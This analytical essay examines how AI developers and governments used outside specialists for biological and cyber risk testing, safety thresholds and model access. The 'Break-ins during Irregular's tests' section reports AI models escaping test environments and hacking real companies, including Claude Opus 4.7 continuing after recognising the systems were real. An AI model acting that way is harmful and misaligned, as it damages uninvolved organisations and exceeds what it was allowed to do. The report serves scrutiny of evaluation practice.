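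A private suite solves the problem of leaked answers. Irregular could also test GPT-5 with and without its safeguards. But outsiders can't judge how hard the challenges are, as with SecureBio's private tests. Competitions against people provide an independent check. Anthropic entered Claude in several during 2025. Claude often finished in the top quarter, although the best human teams still beat it on the hardest problems.

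Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it needed outside partners because they offered test environments "more diverse than we could build alone" and gave independent assessments. This is strong evidence that even a developer with security engineers can't do all its own cyber testing. Anthropic had engineers who could write challenges, but building many realistic networks and keeping them up to date is enough work for a separate company.

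The tests had also moved closer to real attacks. Anthropic reported Claude Mythos 5's results on CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measure whether a model can find new weaknesses in software. In 2023, OpenAI's contractors had found that GPT-4 was worse than existing tools at this task. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated test environment. The models then reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

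### Break-ins during Irregular's tests

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into real systems. All six runs involved Irregular's test environment, and together they affected three organisations.

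The models had been attempting capture-the-flag challenges against fictional companies. Anthropic told them in its instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. In one challenge, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, its written reasoning showed that it eventually identified the systems as real, but it continued.

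In a second challenge, Mythos 5 published harmful software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the application was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed anything.

Three other developers had the same problem. OpenAI disclosed its case on 4 August, according to Hamit's (2026) article for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. Meta followed a day later. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta's model was Muse Spark and that Irregular described the cause as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had found.

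Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that the model guessed a password in one case and used login details it found in public files in the other two. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had stopped in all three cases.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described a fictional target that had the same name as a real company or website. They may have been running the same exercise, in which case one badly chosen name misled models from all three developers, perhaps into the same company's systems. A mistake in a shared biology test can also affect several developers, but an error in SecureBio's answer key would only give them wrong scores, while a mistake in a live cyber test can harm people who have nothing to do with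 it.

### Who was responsible

The companies described the cause differently. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic described "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Irregular said it had fixed all known issues "on our end", which implies there could have been faults elsewhere. Each company had an interest in how the public divided the blame, but Anthropic's account is the most persuasive because it admits specific failures of its own.

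Irregular provided the environment and chose the name of the fictional company. Anthropic wrote the instructions, which wrongly told Claude that it was offline and put no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had listed which systems were part of the test. It also supplied the models without the filters and monitoring that normally block misuse, which it believed would have stopped the attacks. Both companies could have checked the internet connection more thoroughly beforehand or read the logs more carefully.

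So Irregular was responsible for not sealing the test environment, and Anthropic for not checking it before putting in a model without its usual safeguards. I think the developer should carry more of the responsibility in such cases, because it decides whether to remove the safeguards and is in the best position to know what the model might do without them. Contractors test unreleased models partly to find that out.

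The same fault affected four clients, which strengthens the case for blaming the contractor. But all four developers had also trusted the environment without discovering that it was online. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, and the company found the problem in July only because another company's accident had prompted it to look.

A shared contractor helped spread the warning. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular said it informed the affected developers late that month. Meta confirmed that it learned of its breach from Irregular. If each developer had used a different firm, the others might not have known to check.

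Anthropic promised to monitor its test records continuously and to examine its contractors' systems more rigorously. It was also discussing an independent review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. Irregular said it was preparing a white paper on how to run cyber tests safely, and Meta promised a full account of its own case. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Adkins said Google had worked with its partner on changes to the testing process.

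The developers decided what to make public. Anthropic published its account three days after it began notifying the affected organisations. Google notified the authorities and made sure the three companies knew, but it saw no need to disclose the break-ins publicly because they had caused no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. The public therefore learned about Google's case about seven weeks after Anthropic's, although Irregular had known about both since late July.

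## What the developers' rules took from outside

Contractors wrote questions and built simulated networks, but a developer's own rules determine what happens when a model does well on them. Anthropic published the first such rules in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Outside influence could appear in the rules' credits or in wording that matches what specialists had already found.

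### The first thresholds

Anthropic based its rules loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous organisms. It placed its models of the time at AI Safety Level 2. A model would reach Level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic applied this definition to both biological and cyber misuse.

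OpenAI rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and promised to stop developing any model that was still rated critical with its safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two thresholds for biology and two for cyber.

| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Level 3 | Substantially raises the risk of a deliberate catastrophe | Same definition |
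| OpenAI, "high" | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or gives real help to anyone with basic training | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan |
| Google DeepMind | Significantly helps a non-expert develop a known threat, or an expert develop a new and severe one | Fully automates opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, or enables an amateur to carry out severe attacks |

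In their biology thresholds, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both separated help for a beginner from help for an expert creating something new. Google DeepMind cited both earlier policies in a footnote, so it may have borrowed the distinction. The cyber thresholds have less in common, which suggests that the developers had no agreed outside view to copy.

None of these thresholds contains a number. OpenAI came closest with its "medium" cyber level, giving the example of a model that more than doubles the speed of an attacker's key tasks.

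### What ARC Evals contributed

Anthropic did set a numerical threshold for a different danger, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. A model would reach Level 3 if it completed at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. One success in ten attempts counted as completing a task.

This rule was cautious. Anthropic listed five sample tasks, so a model would have to complete at least three. A model with only a 10% chance of success on each attempt at any task would still have about a 77% chance of doing so.

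ARC Evals advised on these tests, as did Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals in the policy for "substantial advice and collaboration", and wrote in its announcement that the group's expertise had helped "particularly regarding evaluations for autonomous capabilities". These acknowledgements and the credit for the original idea cover the general design of the rules and the tests of autonomy, but not knowledge of biological weapons.

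The outside influence on cyber testing is less clear. At least three of the five sample tasks involved breaking into practice machines or stealing access credentials, and these were the only hacking tests Anthropic described in the policy. ARC Evals therefore probably influenced how the company first planned to test hacking, even though Anthropic treated these tasks as tests of autonomy.

### Who else the developers credited

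Anthropic named two more outsiders, Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of Pattern Labs. They were writing a report on how to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and Anthropic based its security commitments on their work. The work required knowledge of how attackers break into companies, which Anthropic used to protect its models from theft, not to decide when a model had become too good at hacking. Google DeepMind likewise matched its security levels to a scale from RAND.

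For biology, Anthropic mentioned only "a number of world-class biosecurity experts", without naming them or Gryphon. It had yet to consult those experts or work with cyber experts, so its first policy was partly a promise to learn about the threats.

Google DeepMind gave the fullest credits. Eight people, including Rohin Shah and Seb Farquhar, developed its framework under seven leaders, including the chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Another 26 people contributed. The company thanked METR (formerly ARC Evals) for its expertise on the general approach but named no biosecurity firm. The list doesn't give employers, so it could include an outside biologist. But Dragan and colleagues wrote that an in-house Frontier Safety Team had coordinated the work, and Google DeepMind was still exploring how to involve independent outsiders in its risk assessments.

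OpenAI named no authors and thanked nobody for help with its thresholds. It made its Preparedness team responsible for keeping the risk levels appropriate. An advisory group from across the company would review the team's proposals, and OpenAI's leadership would decide, although the board could overrule its decisions. Outsiders would later audit test results and get access to models for further testing.

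### Findings that reached the rules

The credits understate what the developers learned from specialists. In July 2023, Anthropic reported that its models could sometimes produce "sophisticated, accurate, useful, and detailed knowledge", though not frequently in most areas. Two months later, its policy described dangerous help in terms of the same five qualities, in the same order: "sophistication, accuracy, usefulness, detail, and frequency".

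Gryphon's work affected both the wording of Anthropic's first rules and the first rating under them. Anthropic had worked out with its experts how accurate and frequent an answer must be to cause harm. It also relied on the project's results when it placed Claude 2 at Level 2, because it judged that the model could sometimes supply dangerous information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the risk much.

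OpenAI's framework also shows signs of outside influence. The company justified its "medium" level for biology partly by arguing that a model might help people learn critical information faster. GPT-4's red team had reported that the model saved time in this way, though OpenAI's later controlled study did not find this.

OpenAI also included a sample scorecard to show how it might record a rating. One entry describes biologists with doctorates who use a search engine, with or without GPT, and are scored on accuracy, completeness and innovation. Another describes undergraduates with some coursework in biology. These entries closely resemble the controlled study that Gryphon helped OpenAI run. The "high" threshold also mentions a person with an introductory university course in biology, which was the entry requirement for the study's student group.

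The study was probably under way when OpenAI wrote the framework, but the match doesn't show who influenced whom. Gryphon may have suggested the two groups, or OpenAI may have chosen them and asked Gryphon for suitable tasks.

The source of OpenAI's cyber knowledge is harder to trace. OpenAI explained its thresholds with claims about how attackers work. For example, it wrote that the skill of carrying out an attack is scarce and usually comes from experience, and that attackers can already buy weaker capabilities cheaply. These claims probably came from someone who knew the field, but that could have been an employee on the security team or one of the contractors who had tested GPT-4.

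Google DeepMind's explanation of its biology threshold does not seem to draw on OpenAI's study, the most relevant experiment then available. Google DeepMind wrote that a lack of knowledge kept many biological threats out of reach for non-experts. Four months earlier, OpenAI had concluded that dangerous information was easier to find than it had expected. It thought a lack of laboratory access and scientific expertise was more likely to stop people. Google DeepMind may have had good reasons to disagree, but it did not give them in the framework.

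The table below divides the work on each policy into the four jobs. "Staff" includes cases where a developer described its own process and credited no outsider.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2023 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing the threat | Biology: outside experts with staff. Cyber: unknown | Unknown | Staff; any outside help unknown |
| Writing the tests | Biology: Gryphon with staff. Cyber: only the autonomy tasks, with advice from ARC Evals | Biology: Gryphon with staff. Cyber: unknown | Biology: unknown. Cyber: staff, plus public and commercial challenges |
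| Elicitation | Mostly staff; experts also worked around refusals | Staff | Staff |
| Setting the threshold | Staff, with advice on the general approach from ARC Evals | Staff | Staff, with advice on the general approach from METR |

### Whether the developers bought the knowledge

The case that developers bought their threat knowledge is strongest for Anthropic's work on biology. The company said its "most important starting point" was working with experts who had decades of experience. Gryphon was a contractor whose project came before the policy, and Anthropic could hardly have written the policy in the same terms without it.

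The case is much weaker for the other outside contributions. Anthropic didn't mention paying the grant-funded ARC Evals, so the advice on the general design of the rules was probably free. Once Anthropic had published its policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could copy the idea without paying anyone.

The developers also had some relevant knowledge of their own. Dario Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics, and OpenAI employed Sarah Shoker, who led its red teaming on weapons proliferation. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* (2023) lists six internal teams among those driving the company's research on safety and security. But people with a background in science or policy do not necessarily know where attackers fail, and Anthropic would have had little reason to start with outside experts if its staff had already known.

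Developers can also hire specialists permanently. Anthropic advertised for a biosecurity scientist to join its own red team in an undated job notice, *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) As such teams grew, the distinction between inside and outside knowledge was likely to become less clear.

In RAND's study, Mouton and colleagues wrote that "much of the specialized knowledge for AI threat assessments" lies within the companies that develop the systems. This seems to contradict the idea that developers bought their knowledge from outside. Taken literally, it would mean that the developers needed outsiders less than they claimed.

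Mouton and colleagues probably meant knowledge about the models. They made the remark, without giving evidence, while explaining why governments had limited ability to understand or regulate AI. Their study also counts against a broader reading, because RAND staffed the attacking teams with only its own people and Gryphon's. That would have been hard if knowledge of biological attacks had been mostly inside the companies.

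Read narrowly, the remark fits the evidence on elicitation, which was mostly the developers' own work.

### Why nobody could supply a threshold

Knowledge of the threats was not enough to settle how much help from a model would be too much. After its controlled study, OpenAI admitted that it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous. Casagrande, the head of Gryphon, co-authored that admission, so Gryphon apparently had no well-founded threshold to sell to OpenAI.

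The number of people who want to attack is missing, and an example with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose 1% of people with some scientific training could do the technical work of a biological attack without a model, and 11% could with one. If ten people with this training want to attack, the expected number of capable attackers rises from 0.1 to 1.1. If only one does, it rises from 0.01 to 0.11.

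The model's effect on ability is the same in both cases, but the added danger is ten times greater in the first. A biosecurity firm can write a test that measures the rise from 1% to 11%, but it has no special way of knowing how many people want to attack, which is more a matter for the police and intelligence services. Even with both numbers, someone would have to decide how much added danger is acceptable.

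*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, tries to bridge this gap. It considers a rise of the same size, ten percentage points, in the share of science and engineering graduates who could do a difficult part of the work. It then uses past cases, expert estimates and forecasting methods to estimate the resulting risk of attack. This makes the assumptions easier to challenge, though some of the most important inputs are still expert guesses.

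OpenAI also pointed out that how much information is dangerous probably changes as the equipment for turning it into a physical threat becomes easier to get. A threshold that was sensible in 2023 could therefore become too lax even if the models stayed the same. OpenAI had called its thresholds "speculative" when it published them.

### How Anthropic applied and rewrote its rules

Anthropic made its biology threshold more specific in October 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set the threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon and use it. The company said the new version reflected lessons from the policy's first year. The policy still set no formal cyber threshold, but it listed cyber operations among the abilities to investigate with experts' help.

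The wording resembles OpenAI's "high" level from the previous December. By then both companies had worked with Gryphon, so they could have reached the same idea through the same specialists. Anthropic could also have taken it from OpenAI's published rules. Either way, an undergraduate degree was chosen as the dividing line partly for convenience, since it describes a group that researchers can recruit and test.

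The biology threshold first led to stronger safeguards on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its Level 3 protections. These included filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. In 2023 the company had written that the Level 3 requirements might start to matter within a year or two, and the release came 20 months after that.

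Anthropic had concluded only that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model. It needed less evidence for this than it would have needed to show that the model was dangerous.

Outside specialists produced much of the evidence. Results on SecureBio's virology questions had become much less reassuring, and biodefence experts were grading plans that people had written with the new model. In the planning trial that Anthropic reported with Opus 4, people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as people without it, below the roughly fivefold difference that the company had set as its level of concern.

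Anthropic chose caution, though a developer that wanted to avoid the burden of safeguards could have used this result, and the experts' mixed views of an earlier model, to argue that Opus 4 was safe enough. Anthropic's 2023 policy had encouraged caution by calling for tests that would give warning before a model became dangerous. The planned margin was a sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that combines the computing used in training with improvements in method.

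So specialists' evidence left Anthropic without grounds for reassurance, but the company itself decided to treat doubt as a reason for safeguards. It also had some freedom to change the rules, and a revised version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), had taken effect only eight days before the release.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change seems to have come from concern about rivals rather than from a new finding about biological or cyber attacks.

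The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is built around recommendations for the whole industry, a plan for improving safety, and regular risk reports. It also sets out how outsiders review those reports, including how Anthropic picks the reviewers and what access they get. Outsiders thus gained a formal role in the policy, but that role is to critique a risk assessment that Anthropic writes.

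### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed theirs

In April 2025, OpenAI reduced its risk levels to two, high and critical, and divided risks into two groups. According to The Decoder, it put biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement in the group with established safety procedures. Less understood dangers, such as a model copying itself, went into a group for further research.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now address political persuasion through its terms of service instead of this framework, and that it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. As with Anthropic's later rewrite, a competitor's behaviour could now affect how a developer handled a dangerous model. Biologists and security experts could not have derived that rule from their knowledge of threats.

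The critical threshold for cyber also became easier to reach. In 2023, one way for a model to reach it was to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which nobody could have tested. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the 2025 version requires this ability in many well-defended, critical real-world systems. This standard is still very demanding, but a tester could gather evidence on whether a model meets it.

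Outsiders may have helped with the change. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company engages experts "across and beyond OpenAI", a phrase that doesn't specify who they were or what they contributed. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders continued to oversee the framework and recommend safeguards.

The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the revision, calling the cyber threshold for the "high" level vague and the one for the "critical" level extremely high. It also warned that models might greatly strengthen human hackers before the models could automate an attack. Even so, less than a year and a half after the revision, OpenAI decided that a model had reached the critical level.

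In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that test results, "in addition to expert assessments", meant it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It is unclear from this phrase whether the experts were employees or outsiders. Anthropic had reasoned very similarly about Opus 4.

OpenAI confirmed the rating in September after gathering more evidence. Its *Path to Astra* says the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". Under the 2023 wording, which covered all software, Astra might not have qualified on that basis.

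By then OpenAI was planning to change its rules again, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August. The same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra had shown the risks were growing. Both concerned things OpenAI's own models had done, so the pressure for this change came more from events and tests than from a specialist's prediction.

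In August, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that OpenAI had also disbanded Preparedness, the team that looked after its thresholds, and divided its work on cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks among other units. In late October, OpenAI was still using the April 2025 thresholds to rate a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Help Net Security.

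Google DeepMind has revised its framework more gradually. The second version (Google DeepMind, 2025) added deceptive alignment, the danger that a model only appears to share its developer's aims. In September 2025, the company narrowed its definitions to the threats it thought needed the strictest controls and described how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It presented these changes as improvements to its own risk assessment and did not attribute them to any particular outside finding.

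New laws may do more to make developers record outside advice than the developers' own revisions to their rules. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. It has a section on input from external experts, which the company's first rules lacked. But OpenAI (2026) said it still bases its definitions of the most serious risks on the Preparedness Framework.

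Outside experts still don't appear to have a veto over OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company's internal advisory group may review those decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

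## Whether the same specialists could have worked for governments

The outside experts who advise OpenAI leave the final decision to the company. A government could have hired the same people to test models for the public. Whether the developers' early contracts prevented this depends on four claims, which are easy to run together:

1. The specialists were able and willing to work for governments.
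2. Governments wanted such tests at the time.
3. Governments could get good enough access to the models.
4. The developers' contracts used up something that governments would otherwise have had.

If the claims about ability, demand and access are all true, the specialists could have done the work for governments. The developers can be blamed for obstructing governments only if their contracts also deprived governments of something they needed.

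### Gryphon, RAND and their government clients

Gryphon advised governments long before it tested a chatbot. In October 2014, the Obama administration paused federal funding for gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen to learn how it might become more dangerous. The following March, the National Institutes of Health gave Gryphon a $1.1 million contract to analyse the research's risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. The government's biosecurity advisory board, NSABB, advised on the design of the analysis and then used the results, according to its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain of Function Research* (2016).

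The job resembled Gryphon's later work on AI. The firm had to estimate how much a useful kind of science added to the danger of a pandemic, for a client that would then decide what to allow. Because important data were missing, it could compare risks but could not put an absolute figure on them. Its work on GPT-4 years later had a similar limit, since it could help measure how much the model improved people's answers but could not determine how large an improvement would be dangerous.

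Deloitte lists some of Gryphon's other public clients. For the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the firm built a tool that predicts how a disease will spread between countries. It screened the titles of nearly 200,000 publications about COVID-19 for a workplace safety agency. For the State Department, it trained staff at high-security laboratories in Africa and Southeast Asia to protect their computer systems. Most of these projects concerned outbreaks and laboratory safety, so they are stronger evidence of Gryphon's experience with government work than of its knowledge of deliberate attacks.

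Gryphon kept working for the government while it was testing models. In the year before Deloitte bought the business in April 2024, US agencies committed about $5.5 million to Gryphon in unclassified contracts, according to Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm*. Nearly all of it came from the departments of Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Defense. The figure excludes any classified contracts and any work Gryphon did as a subcontractor. Gryphon was also a founding member of the consortium that advised the US AI Safety Institute.

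Casagrande, Gryphon's founder, took the firm's concerns to the White House in person. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes how the biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector brought a dozen test tubes in a small black box. The tubes held ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had told him what to include. The demonstration shows that Gryphon was willing to share what it knew with the government as well as with its paying clients, although it did not measure uplift.

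RAND's researchers were also available to governments. In September 2023, the British government named RAND staff as partners, including Christopher Mouton, lead author on RAND's red-team study, which came out four months later.

Some people had argued that red teaming for national security needs researchers with security clearances. Mouton and colleagues replied that their RAND study had used no classified information and that they had not considered clearances when choosing researchers. A government could therefore have commissioned much the same study from the same 45 people without giving them access to state secrets.

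Secret knowledge could still be useful to a government deciding how much uplift to tolerate. RAND could invent its attackers, but the government would want to know about real ones. Its intelligence services might have been able to provide that information, which neither RAND nor a developer could have done.

Deloitte's purchase of Gryphon brought Gryphon's staff closer to government. Gryphon's leaders and technical specialists were to join Deloitte's American consulting business, which wanted them for its government and public services practice. Deloitte (2024) said the purchase would strengthen its support for federal agencies. Deloitte also worked with AI developers after the purchase, and Anthropic used its bioweapons questions to test Claude Opus 4.

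So Gryphon and RAND could work for governments and wanted to. Ability and willingness are the easiest part of the argument to establish.

### When governments began to ask

The British government's efforts have the clearest public record. It announced a taskforce on AI models in April 2023, with £100 million in funding, according to Computer Weekly. By then, OpenAI had already released GPT-4, and Gryphon had been working with developers for about two months. When the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department employed one researcher on the most advanced AI. That researcher had three years' experience and had interrupted his doctorate to take the job.

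Demand then grew quickly. On 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its first partnerships, including those with ARC Evals, RAND and the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits. It argued that a neutral third party needed to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported further partnerships on 20 October. By the end of that month, Hogarth (2023) counted 11 partner organisations, including Gryphon.

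Some of these partnerships were paid contracts. The procurement site Contracts Finder (2023) lists one with Faculty, the British AI company that later worked on tests for Anthropic. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the taskforce, hired Trail of Bits to develop cyber tests (*Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security*, 2023). In January 2024, it began paying Gryphon for research to support the AI Safety Institute, the taskforce's successor (DSIT (2024) gives the final terms). FutureHouse, whose laboratory questions OpenAI later rewrote, got a contract for biology tests in which models could use software tools (DSIT, 2024). DSIT hired Trail of Bits again to evaluate safeguards (*AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation*, 2024).

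Later contracts covered question sets and experiments with people. Deloitte's London firm won the work described in DSIT's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) and, seven months later, the larger contract described in DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025). A company owned by Imperial College agreed to run the laboratory trial described in DSIT's *Human Uplift Studies* (2024).

| Supplier | Work | Value | Date | Source |
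|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | AI safety research | £487,325 | September to November 2023 | Contracts Finder |
| Trail of Bits | Tests of cyber ability | £406,100 | September 2023 | DSIT |
| Trail of Bits | Evaluation of safeguards | About £256,000 | January 2024 | DSIT |
| Gryphon | Research for the AI Safety Institute | £392,487 | January to April 2024 | DSIT |
| FutureHouse | Biology tests with software tools | £235,084 | January 2024 | DSIT |
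| Deloitte | Automated chemistry and biology question sets | £400,000 | July 2024 | DSIT |
| Imperial College Projects | Laboratory uplift trial | £210,281 | August 2024 | DSIT |
| Deloitte | Questions, marking and expert baselines | £950,000 | February 2025 | DSIT |

Gryphon may also have had an earlier contract. Consolidate's *Gryphon Scientific*, a page on a site that collects public spending data, lists £52,776 in October 2023 for a study of how language models could speed up progress in the life sciences.

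The five contracts from September 2023 to January 2024 add up to about £1.8 million, less than 2% of the £100 million the government had announced. That budget had to cover other things too, but a lack of money for specialists does not seem to have held the British effort back.

The US government's main response at the time was to tell developers to test their systems. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies deploying the most advanced systems to check that nobody could use them to produce biological or nuclear weapons. The companies had to report their findings to the federal government but did not have to publish them, according to Mouton and colleagues. The order would have increased demand for people like Gryphon's staff, but mostly from developers.

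President Trump's second administration revoked the order, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*.

Government demand for these specialists therefore depended on the date. Britain had no taskforce to hire them when OpenAI began recruiting experts in August 2022, or when Gryphon began working with developers in February 2023. From September 2023 it was hiring some of the same organisations, about a year after the developers had started.

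### Getting access to the models

A government can test a public chatbot without asking anyone, but the chatbot would refuse some requests, as it did with RAND's teams. Testing a model before its release, or a version that refuses nothing, requires the developer's cooperation.

The British government quickly got a promise of access to AI models, but getting the access took longer. In June 2023, several large AI companies committed to giving it early and deeper access to their models. In its second progress report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) was still working with the companies "to secure this world first model access". In about February 2024, almost eight months after the taskforce had started work, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun testing models before release.

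Gryphon's three-month contract with the institute ran over the same period. The public notices aren't detailed enough to show whether its staff tested any unreleased models. Gryphon had already tested an unreleased Claude for Anthropic in the first half of 2023, about a year before its specialists could have tested such a model for the government.

The terms later became much better. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access the company gave the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, from May 2025. The institute's testers tried to get around the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. They had versions of the models without some of the usual guardrails, prototypes of the safeguards, and OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as misuse. They could read the reasoning of the models that monitor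 users' conversations, and OpenAI switched off selected protections so they could examine the others one at a time.

GPT-4's testers and Gryphon's virologists had nothing like this. The institute and OpenAI met about once a week, and the institute's testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. After each round, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and the institute tried again. By the end, getting past the whole system took sophisticated methods, and an attacker developing one would have set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account. This is OpenAI's version, though the company says the institute agreed that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

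The exercise tested the model's safeguards, not how much the model knows. It also measured success against OpenAI's own definition of biological misuse. A government might have reason to define misuse differently, for instance if its intelligence services were worried about a kind of attack that OpenAI's policy treated as harmless.

By September 2025, OpenAI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, had been evaluating models together for more than a year, in areas including chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. In a separate security test of ChatGPT Agent, CAISI's staff found two previously unknown flaws and combined them with a way of manipulating the model itself. The resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The staff needed skill in both ordinary computer security and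 AI, which is some evidence that a government can build this expertise itself if it gets access.

Both governments tested OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI prepared special configurations for the British testers, which few developers would do unwillingly, and this close cooperation probably improved the tests. But a voluntary agreement also lets a developer choose what to show and withdraw access later. Governments lacked adequate access in 2022 and for most of 2023 but had it by 2025, at least from OpenAI.

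### What the developers' contracts used up

In the earlier lock-picking example, suppose the police also want the locksmith's help. If he works for a lock manufacturer one day a week, the police can hire him for the other four. If his contract makes the test he wrote the manufacturer's property, he may have to write the police a new one. But if the manufacturer has the only copy of its next lock, hiring him won't let the police examine it, even if his contract doesn't limit his time or his use of the test.

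Going by the published hours, developers' biology tests took up little of the specialists' time. Gryphon's experts spent at least 150 hours probing Claude, which is less than four weeks' work for one person. The 18 Gryphon staff on RAND's red teams could have worked up to 1,440 hours in total, almost ten times as long. No developer appears to have paid for that study. Gryphon must have spent many more hours on OpenAI's controlled study, the workshops for Anthropic and the tests with 10,000 attempts. Even so, its largest documented commitment of this kind was to RAND, a policy research organisation.

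Between February 2023 and April 2024, Gryphon worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND, several US agencies and the British government, so the developers had probably not bought up all of its time. Any exclusivity terms in its contracts did not stop it from working for governments or for a rival developer. A narrower restriction could still have applied, such as a ban on using one client's questions for another.

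The British contract gives a rough idea of how much capacity Gryphon had left. DSIT first agreed to pay the company $334,523 for eight weeks, then added $167,262 for another four. Both work out at about $41,815 a week, which suggests that the same team stayed on. If each person cost $8,000 a week, a figure I made up for illustration, that would pay for about five people. Gryphon could apparently spare a team of roughly that size in the same month that the OpenAI and RAND studies came out.

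The reason DSIT gave for not holding a competition is better evidence of scarcity. According to its *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024), the services "can only be supplied by Gryphon Scientific LLC". If that was literally true, no other supplier could have made up for the time Gryphon spent with developers.

I doubt that the claim that only one supplier could do the job was literally true. Procurement rules let a department skip a competition in that case, so a department in a hurry has a reason to make the claim. DSIT used almost the same words for Trail of Bits and FutureHouse, and the notice for Faculty refers to a "unique capability". When the department invited bids for chemistry and biology question sets in 2024, it received four, and it received three for the larger contract that followed. By then at least some other firms thought they could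 do the work, though bidding doesn't prove that they could have done it well.

However, Gryphon may well have been the only convincing choice in December 2023, partly because of the developers. Many firms had worked on biosecurity, but few had spent most of a year testing language models. When the Taskforce introduced ARC Evals, it mentioned the group's earlier work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, who led Trail of Bits' project, had run the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes computer code, while working at OpenAI. In these cases, people gained experience through the developers' money and models, and the British government could then use that experience.

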